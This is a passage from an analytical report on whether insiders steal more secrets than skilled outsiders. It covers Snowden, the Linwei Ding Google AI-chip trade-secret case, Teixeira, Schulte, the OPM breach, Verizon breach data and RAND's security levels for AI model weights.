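A person with Snowden's skill but no account could have reached almost none of this material. The NSA kept its internal network, NSANet, disconnected from the internet, so Wget on a home computer could not have reached it. Even a colleague's stolen password would have been useless without a terminal on the network.

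Such networks are not completely sealed. In 2008 the NSA discovered that a memory stick carrying malicious software had infected the military's secure internal network, according to The Week's *How Edward Snowden stole his cache of NSA secrets*. But an outsider who got software in that way would still have had to find the right documents remotely and get them out of the network. That would probably take purpose-built software and a lot of luck, and Snowden's methods needed neither. His work at Booz Allen suggests he may have known something about such attacks, but getting hired was far easier for someone with his qualifications.

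### The legal position

US prosecutors charged Snowden in 2013 with theft and violations of the Espionage Act (Esposito and Cole, 2013). Unlike Manning, he has never stood trial, so no court has tested the rival accounts of how he took the documents. His supporters say he was on his way to Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport and stranded him in Russia. Russia gave him asylum in August 2013 and citizenship in 2022, and he still lives there. He has said he would return if he could argue in court that he acted in the public interest, a defence the Espionage Act does not permit, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

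### Whistleblowing and harm

The House Intelligence Committee says Snowden was not a whistleblower, because he gave secrets to the press rather than to an inspector general or Congress. It found no evidence that he had formally complained about surveillance. Snowden said he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors, and that the law did not protect contractors who went further. The committee replies that a 1998 law let contractors take complaints to Congress and that a Defense Department regulation would have protected him, but it admits that the law did not explicitly forbid retaliation. Snowden therefore had an official channel, but also some reason to distrust it. Whether he was a whistleblower in the everyday sense depends more on what he revealed than on whether he used that channel.

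The committee says Snowden did "tremendous damage", that the agencies lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives because of some disclosures, and that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy. It withheld nearly all its examples, so the public cannot assess them. Gellman accepts that there was some damage but believes the good was much greater. He also questions what should count as damage. After he helped reveal that the NSA was tapping the links between technology companies' data centres, Google, Yahoo and others encrypted those links, so the agency lost a source of intelligence and the companies' users gained privacy. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had been illegal.

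That ruling supports Snowden's case for revealing the phone programme, but not for copying everything else. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents and warned that American troops would face greater danger in a future war if Russia or China had them. Snowden has said that he gave everything he had to journalists and took nothing to Russia. If that is true, the danger he created is much smaller than the one the Pentagon described.

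## How did a Google engineer copy AI chip and infrastructure documents?

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding moved about 14,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account, while looking first for a job in China and then for investors there. He leaked nothing to the press and claimed no public purpose. Ding, a Chinese national who also goes by Leon, had studied in Dalian and California and worked for two American chip design firms before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019.

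The Wire China published the fullest account of Ding's trial the week after the January 2026 verdict, so it describes him as guilty of economic espionage. The judge acquitted him of that charge that August.

### What Ding took

Google trains its AI models on thousands of chips working together as one supercomputer. It designs some of these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys others, called GPUs, from Nvidia. Ding developed software that made the GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres.

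The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the TPUs and their software, two concern Google's GPU systems and their software, and two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. An earlier charge also covered the design of Google's cluster management system, the software that distributes work among the chips.

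The documents Ding copied described how to build and run the machines on which Google trains models such as Gemini. He did not take model weights, which are needed to run Gemini itself, and neither of the two indictments in his case alleges that he did. He copied text and diagrams by pasting them into a notes program, and he could not have copied terabytes of weights that way.

### Files, documents and pages

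Published figures for the size of the theft range from 500 to 14,000, partly because some are counts of files and others of pages. Prosecutors also raised their count. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 files of confidential information. The second indictment, eleven months later, alleged more than 1,000 for the same account and period. Neither indictment explains the increase, but presumably investigators had gone through more of the account by then.

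Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that the total at trial was 1,255 documents. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

| Figure | What it counts | When prosecutors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's personal account | March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same, on a later count | February 2025 |
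| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded from May 2022 to May 2023 | Trial, January 2026 |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part alleged to contain trade secrets | Trial, January 2026 |

The last row explains the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The alleged secrets made up about one in twelve of the documents Ding copied and about one in six of the pages.

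The Hacker News (2026) misreported the 2,000 pages as 2,000 documents, and Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) misreported the 14,000 pages as 14,000 files. The jury convicted Ding on seven categories, not on each document, so the verdict doesn't establish how many of the 105 documents held real secrets.

### How the documents left Google

Ding's job gave him what the first two of the five steps in a theft require: a Google account and permission to read confidential material about the company's AI data centres.

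Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how many other people could read the documents he copied. The indictments say that Google limited the trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The extent of access mattered because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Both claims may be partly true. Google did enforce some limits, since its network blocked Ding from opening some documents in late December 2023, but he already had permission to read the ones he copied.

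Ding found the documents on Moma, Google's internal website. In August 2022 a Chinese business partner, Yuan Ye, asked him whether he had heard of Moma, and Ding replied that he knew it completely. Yuan wanted him to tell colleagues about it and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. The exchange is good evidence that he knew he should not take the documents.

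Ding pasted text and screenshots from confidential documents into notes on his work laptop, then saved the notes as PDF files. He had kept these notes since his first day at Google, on everything from chips to a self-help book. On 21 May 2022 he uploaded 129 of the PDFs to a personal account on Google's storage service. Over the next two months he brought the total to nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors later called trade secrets. He uploaded a second batch in 2023, finishing on 2 May.

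The theft was complete once the files were out of Google's control. In December 2023, Ding also downloaded the trade secrets from his personal account to his own computer. This made little practical difference because he already controlled the account, but it later mattered a good deal in court.

### Why the monitoring missed it

Google's security staff testified that one system logged about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that another recorded six million uploads and downloads. No team can read that many entries, so Google relied on software to flag suspicious ones, a control called data loss prevention.

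Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that Ding's way of copying removed information the software relied on, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. Without that information, the uploads were no longer recognizable as Google's documents, even though they contained the company's secrets.

It is less clear that Ding chose this method to avoid detection. A prosecutor told the jury that he had bypassed the monitoring, and according to the indictments, the method "helped" him evade it. But he had been taking notes in the same program for three years before the first upload, so he may have started copying this way out of habit. He certainly meant to keep the uploads secret, whatever he understood about the software.

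Google had logged the uploads all along but, like the NSA with Snowden, searched the records only after the copying was over.

### The badge and the first warning

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, which made Google's security staff suspect that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

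Six days later, Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned Ding by video call while Ding was in China. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He said the files were evidence of his work at Google, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of the company's confidential information. Fuller did not know about the 14,000 pages in the first account, and he closed the case.

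Ding's download of those documents came less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he made it after signing the statement.

Office records also made Ding appear to be at work in California while he was in China. Before leaving, he had given his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time, which she did on 4, 6 and 8 December. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a company, and that it was not unusual for colleagues to scan one another's badges after Google told staff to return to the office.

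Google had a control for almost exactly this situation. According to the indictments, it compared the location of an employee's network connection with the location of their badge and alerted the security team if the two conflicted. But The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The indictments describe the company's security favourably, but prosecutors needed to show that Google had protected its secrets, and a list of controls does not show that they worked. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific".

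### A tip from outside

Ding's public pitch for his company, Zhisuan, finally led to his exposure. He gave it on 24 November 2023 at an event for investors in Beijing. Late on 28 December, someone outside Google told Google about the presentation. The informant's identity is not public.

Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour. The next morning he entered its campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. He then deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop, and about half an hour later Google remotely locked it. The FBI still found the documents in his personal account two weeks later.

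Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next morning, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google itself detected only the theft of the 66 files in December. It missed the main uploads for 19 months and found them because of the tip. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft.

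### Did anyone benefit from the copies?

There is much less evidence that Ding profited from the secrets than that he copied them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or even that he had opened the notes after uploading them. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them."

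Ding wanted to profit from what he knew. He had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020, and in May 2022, the month of his first upload, he had a video call with Yuan, who ran a young technology company called Rongshu. Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, or about $14,800. They later planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training AI models. They pitched the idea to three well-known investment firms in April 2023, and all three declined.

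After parting from Yuan, Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and invests in new companies. He listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding controlled. The day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the reference, Ding installed a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and in November 2023 agreed to invest in return for 7% of Zhisuan. Its standard payment for that stake was $300,000.

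This money is weak evidence that the documents were useful. Ding's slides advertised his experience with Google's computing platform and described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a platform, and he could have made those claims without copying any documents.

The timing of the uploads gave prosecutors a better argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, they told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. One of the firms that turned him down in April 2023 had complained that the pitch lacked detail. He may have been collecting answers for investors, and he could have used what he learned without opening the copies, because he had read the documents to make his notes. But the timing is stronger evidence of his intent than of what he did with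 the documents.

The defence was right that nobody was shown to have received the 105 documents, but Google's information did reach at least one outsider through a video. MiraclePlus had asked for a product demonstration, and Ding uploaded a video from his work computer that anyone with the link could watch. Computer logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened it. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

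Expert witnesses also disagreed about how useful the documents were. According to the government's expert testimony, they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, a process that had taken Google over ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, said it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of the system from them.

These opinions are compatible, because plans can save an engineer years of work and still not be nearly enough to build the machine. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and could hardly have manufactured a TPU. The GPU documents were probably more relevant to a company that planned to buy Nvidia chips, though it would still have needed the chips and a lot of money.

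### The defence case

Ding pleaded not guilty to every charge. His lawyers said the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work. They also said that he was planning a start-up before leaving a large employer, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. One of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime.

Their main legal argument was that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that Google's patents had already made much of the technology public, and that its confidentiality labels were so inconsistent that one appeared on a cartoon. They also argued that the documents had little value on their own. Krsulich compared them to one piece of a puzzle and said the real value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres.

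The jury rejected this after about three hours of deliberation. It never heard that Ding had told the FBI on the day of the search that he had taken the notes "only for my career". The judge had excluded the interview because the agents did not read him his rights.

### A "feeble" theft

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, as later describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The description fits Ding's commercial plans better than his copying. His fake referee and public boasting were clumsy, and the boasting got him caught. Yet he took about 14,000 pages from Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, which did not notice for a year and a half.

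The copying took very little technical skill. Ding bypassed no barriers to reach the documents, built no special tools, and did not need an automatic download program like those Manning and Snowden used. The intern's help with the badge came seven months after the last of the main uploads, so it hid his trip to China and played no part in the copying. Ding was an experienced engineer, but he could have copied the documents without knowing how a chip works. His expertise would have helped him choose what to copy, and he would have needed far more of it to use the material.

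### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. The jury convicted him of all fourteen on 29 January 2026.

The two offences require different intent. Theft of trade secrets requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner and to know that the theft will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. Neither offence requires anyone to gain from the secrets, so the jury could convict Ding without proof that he had used or shared the files.

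The espionage charges covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from autumn 2023. That autumn, he met with a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state bodies as possible customers, and applied to a government programme for recruiting talent from abroad, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from this what Ding had intended months earlier.

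Prosecutors answered that his plan might go back to May 2022. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, by which time he was certainly courting state bodies. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same documents twice by moving them. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he also told prosecutors they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

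The judge upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the government trade secrets.

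Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, or knew that he would, and they failed to do so. The Next Web summarised the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China, but the law does not require that. Chhabria had refused to dismiss the charges before the trial because, as Courthouse News reported, a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that timing and even a defendant's "ineptitude" can undermine proof of intent.

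Ding's nationality was an issue throughout the case. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors denied this and told the jury that wanting China to succeed was not a crime. After the trial, Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

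### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

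The State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities on 19 October, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The five were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a related partnership. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The sanctions seem to conflict with the prosecutors' account at trial. Prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as a company that Ding deceived with a false reference, and they had not shown that it received any of the 105 documents. But the sanctions law also covers those who benefit from a theft, and the government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so the sanctions are poor evidence that the documents reached China.

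MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing his conviction, so the guilty verdicts on the seven theft counts may not be final.

A judge overturned Ding's conviction for economic espionage in August, but many sources still describe him as a convicted spy. The Justice Department's January announcement calls his case the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, which was correct at the time. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), a repost of a Voice of America report, repeated the espionage conviction in October. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) covered the same sanctions and correctly described a conviction for stealing trade secrets.

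## Do insiders generally take more than skilled outsiders?

Manning, Snowden and Ding each took a great deal and needed little technical skill to copy it.

| | Access held | Skill needed | Volume taken | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Ordinary account on a secret network with about half a million users | Low: free programs and a list of links | More than 720,000 records | She told an online acquaintance, who reported her |
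| Snowden | Administrator's rights and a top-secret clearance | Low for copying, moderate for getting files out | Perhaps 1.5 million documents copied | Journalists published some of them |
| Ding | Engineer's account on Google's internal network | Very low: copying and pasting | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Someone outside Google sent a tip |

The employers of Manning, Snowden and Ding all needed help to discover the main copying. But three people are too few to show how insiders compare with outsiders, and these three are famous partly because they took so much. Other cases fit the pattern less well.

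### Wide access and a small haul

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to more sensitive material than Manning but took far less. He maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod, a job that came with a top-secret clearance and an account on a top-secret network. In 2022 he began typing out intelligence reports for friends on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. Later he took printed documents home and posted photographs of them. He shared hundreds of documents, many about the war in Ukraine.

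This took no technical skill, and Teixeira was not especially careful. Superiors caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him the next month to stop looking into it. In early 2023 a colleague saw him reading material unrelated to his job, but he kept his access. The leak became public in April 2023, after other people spread the photographs to larger sites, and the FBI arrested him within days. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

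Teixeira took far less than his access allowed. He wanted to impress a small group of friends, who had no use for an archive of 700,000 records. Even so, a few hundred of his documents could easily do more damage than thousands of old reports, because some were only weeks old and described Ukraine's air defences in the middle of a war.

### An insider who needed skill

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In April 2016, after he quarrelled with a colleague, the agency took away some of his administrator rights. Prosecutors said he used a connection that still worked to restore a server to an earlier state in which he had those rights, copied its backup files, and then deleted the logs. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes, including possessing images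 of child sexual abuse.

Schulte did get past a real barrier, since the CIA had withdrawn the permission he needed. In that respect he resembles many of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied. But he still had an account on a network that outsiders could not reach, and he knew the server because he had helped run it. The agency's weak security also made the theft easy. Its own task force found in 2017 that staff shared administrators' passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media.

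The task force could not establish how much he took, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even 180 gigabytes is a lot of data, and he might have taken less, or nothing, if he had had only one of the two advantages.

### Outsiders who took records on 22 million people

In 2014 and 2015, hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. American officials suspected China. The largest set came from background investigations of 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for jobs or clearances. The application forms ask about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

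The hackers who breached the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had no permission to see any of the data they took. In May 2014 they logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor and installed software that let them control OPM's machines remotely. OPM was already watching a different intrusion. It expelled those intruders later that month but missed the hackers using the contractor's credentials, who copied the background files that summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM discovered this second intrusion in April 2015.

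A stolen login makes an outsider look like an employee, but the OPM hackers first had to steal one, then explore an unfamiliar network and stay hidden for months. Their success therefore depended much more on skill than Manning's did. Poor defences also helped them, because OPM let many users log in with only a password.

Manning took 720,000 records, far fewer than were taken in the OPM breach. Embassy cables and personnel files are hardly equivalent, but the OPM case shows that outsiders can also take secrets on a huge scale.

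### Two accusations at AI companies

Two recent cases involve companies that develop leading AI models. Both rest on allegations.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had worked on its Grok model. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of copying trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. The complaint did not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ended up working there.

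xAI said it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then confessed in a handwritten note and in meetings that his lawyer attended. It also accused him of changing the password to an account that held some of the files. This is one party's account in a civil suit, not a court's finding. If it is accurate, Li needed little skill, as Ding did, but his employer noticed within 17 days.

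The other case concerns Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder in a conference room, plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded Alfozan about six times that month near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

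Alfozan could enter the building, but his job gave him no right to hear what executives said in that room. In Bishop and Gates's terms, he was an insider with respect to the office and an outsider with respect to the meetings. If the allegations are true, he used his access to the office to gain access to the meetings.

It is unclear how much skill this took. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the recorder as a sophisticated device with advanced encryption and a way of sending data meant to evade monitoring. But the device in the FBI's photograph has the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists. The FBI also alleges that Alfozan asked a chatbot about building, installing and encrypting recorders. If that is true, much of the skill may have come from the chatbot.

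OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets.

Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also cited his messages to a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in the kingdom. Focal News says that footage from 5 October shows him planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier. ABC News and Forlini describe him looking behind the television, which is more plausible.

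According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Alfozan's defence says prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. A magistrate judge first held Alfozan as a flight risk, then agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked for a reversal the next day, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

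### How often are insiders responsible?

Individual cases cannot show what share of breaches involve insiders. The best-known attempt to measure this is an annual study by Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also investigates breaches. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders were behind 88% of them, and insiders were involved in 12%.

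Most of those insiders exposed data without stealing it, for example by sending it to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet. Verizon attributes only 766 breaches, about 3.4% of the total, to people who deliberately misused their access. The most common motive for misuse was convenience, at 60%, as when an employee emails files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% of the misuse cases and espionage in 4%. If those shares hold for all 766, about 280 breaches, or one in 80 of the total, involved an insider who was after money or spying.

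The comparison with outsiders also needs care, because most outsiders in the data are criminal gangs and many of them are not especially skilled. State-affiliated groups are probably the closest match for a skilled outsider. They appeared in nearly 2,500 breaches, close to 15% of the roughly 16,500 in which Verizon could identify the type of outsider. That is more than three times the number of breaches involving deliberate misuse by insiders.

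These figures depend on how Verizon classifies people. It counts employees, independent contractors and interns as internal, suppliers and outsourced IT firms as partners, and former employees as external. Snowden, who worked for outside firms, might well count as a partner. Many of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied would count as external because they had already left their jobs.

The sample matters even more. Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and Verizon calls the result a sample of convenience. It also acknowledges that it is less likely to hear about classified breaches, so its data tends to miss thefts like Manning's.

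The insider share of breaches can change a lot depending on who contributes data. It was 20% in the 2023 edition, 35% in 2024, 18% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Insiders around the world are unlikely to have become much more dangerous in one year and much less dangerous in the next. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* attributes the 2024 jump partly to new contributors who documented breaches that organisations had to disclose by law. ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* notes that 73% of the internal breaches in the 2024 edition were errors.

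### How much does each breach cost?

The statistic that best supports the idea that insiders do more damage is almost twenty years old. Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2008) drew on more than 500 of the company's own investigations between 2004 and 2007. Insiders caused 18% of the breaches. TaoSecurity's *Verizon Business Report Speaks Volumes* (2008) reports that the median breach by an insider involved 375,000 records, compared with 187,500 for business partners and 30,000 for outsiders.

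The ratio of more than twelve to one is weak evidence about the theft of secrets, because retailers and food and drink businesses made up over half of the sample and government bodies 2%. Verizon's investigators also judged that 83% of the attacks were not highly difficult, so the comparison is mostly between insiders and fairly ordinary criminals.

A median also doesn't reflect the few enormous breaches in which most records are lost. The next year's report covered 285 million records from 90 breaches, an average of more than 3 million each. DShield's *2009 Data Breach Investigation Report* (2009) reports that three-quarters of the breaches came from outside and that about 90% of the records involved organised crime groups. Outsiders could therefore have taken far more records in total even if the typical insider breach was larger.

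The gap may also have narrowed. Verizon's *Results and Analysis* reports that the median internal breach had fallen to 80,000 records by 2022, and that most internal breaches were errors. An employee who accidentally exposes a customer database can lose more records than a thief who selects ten documents.

When secrets are stolen, the number of records taken can be almost meaningless. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, gave the Soviet Union the names of people who were secretly working for the United States. The names would fit on one sheet of paper, but the Soviet Union executed at least ten of those people.

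### Spies who were caught

Studies of American spies deal with secrets directly, but they are even less useful for comparing insiders with outsiders. A Defense Department study published in 2002 covered 150 Americans who spied against their country, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001, or fewer than three a year. The study used unclassified sources and included only people the authorities had identified, so the true number must be higher.

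*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) drew on public accounts of espionage cases and on sabotage files, some of them confidential. The researchers called both spies and saboteurs "insiders." Their sample included no foreign hackers, so the study cannot show what share of stolen secrets insiders take. They also warned that espionage is too rare for random sampling.

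Band and colleagues found that weak physical and electronic access controls helped both spies and saboteurs, and that organisations often ignored broken rules or failed to notice them. Teixeira's superiors did much the same 16 years later. The researchers also found that in several of the most damaging recent cases, including that of Ames, the spies had used official computer systems to search for secrets or store them. This supports the view that insiders owe much of their success to their access, but the study had no outsiders for comparison, so it cannot show how much.

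### Which thefts become known

All of this evidence comes from discovered thefts. Leakers who publish reveal that a theft has happened, and often who did it. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all became known because their material reached the public or because they talked. A state that steals secrets has good reason to keep quiet, because a victim who learns of the theft might change the stolen plans or fix the weakness that allowed it.

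A made-up example shows how much this can distort a list of famous cases. Suppose that insiders and state hackers each steal secrets 100 times. Insiders publish what they took in 20 of their thefts, and the public hears about one in ten of the other thefts by each group. The public then knows of 28 thefts by insiders and 10 by hackers, so insiders appear to have committed almost three-quarters of the thefts when they committed half.

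Insiders who don't make their thefts public are also hard to detect. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979, three years after his background investigation, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001. The CIA's task force admitted that if Schulte's files had gone to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

Although famous cases probably overstate the share of insiders, breach statistics such as Verizon's probably understate the share who steal on purpose. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock up a victim's data and demand payment, featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. Gangs that want a ransom have to announce themselves, and according to Verizon, attackers' own announcements brought more than half of the breaches to light in 2022. An engineer who takes designs to a new job makes no such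 announcement, so the theft is more likely to go unnoticed.

Verizon's data exclude attacks that defenders blocked, and case histories leave out insiders who tried to steal secrets and failed. To compare the odds of success, researchers would need to know how many insiders and outsiders had tried. They would also need to know how many people had access and never tried to take anything.

### Frequency, damage and the part that access plays

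The evidence is fairly clear that outsiders cause many more ordinary data breaches than insiders do, and the gap widens when accidents are excluded. Nobody has a trustworthy rate for the theft of state and commercial secrets.

The claim that insiders generally take more per case than skilled outsiders is unproven. The old Verizon medians support it, but they mostly cover unskilled attacks on businesses such as shops and restaurants. In the largest cases, both insiders and outsiders have taken enormous amounts. The weaker claim, that a single insider can do as much harm as a capable hacking group, is true.

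Comparing the same person with and without access makes a stronger case for its importance. Snowden, Manning and Teixeira could hardly have reached the material from home with the skills they used. Ding would have had to break into Google to read what his job let him open in a browser. For these four, access explains most of the theft. Schulte needed both access and skill, and the OPM hackers had to make up for their lack of access with skill, time and a stolen password. Nobody can assign percentages to access and skill, because each increases the effect of the other. An administrator who can write a script takes more than the two advantages would yield separately.

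## Where do tiered adversary schemes place insiders?

A company cannot prepare for every possible thief, so many security planners use a tiered adversary scheme to decide how capable a thief they want to stop. The scheme sorts attackers into levels by capability and matches defences to each level. For AI companies, the most influential scheme comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND has since reused it for other AI secrets, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to its levels in their safety policies.

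### RAND's categories and levels

RAND's five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, rank operations rather than individual people, based on roughly how many people take part, how expert they are, and how much time and money they have. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that can probably stop operations in that category.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Examples | Matching level |
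|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million for the ten | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
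| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the controls of SL1 and SL2. RAND is less confident about the top level than about the others. It defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the matching operations, or most of them, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it thought no company could yet reach SL5.

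RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation. It then reduces all five to a single scale, on which each category includes the capacities of every category below it. It tells readers worried about an attacker who doesn't match any category to choose the best fit and adjust their defences.

### An insider's place on the scale

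The full definitions rule out existing access for OC1, OC2 and the ten professionals in OC3. RAND includes insiders in OC3 through a separate clause, which describes them as having far less money and expertise than the ten professionals but significant access to sensitive resources. Its example is a senior member of the research team. RAND groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates and terrorist groups on the grounds that defending against each takes a similar investment.

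Manning, Snowden and Ding would presumably all count as OC3, although none of them had a team or a large budget. The example of a senior researcher shouldn't exclude Manning, since her low rank did not stop her from copying the diplomatic cables.

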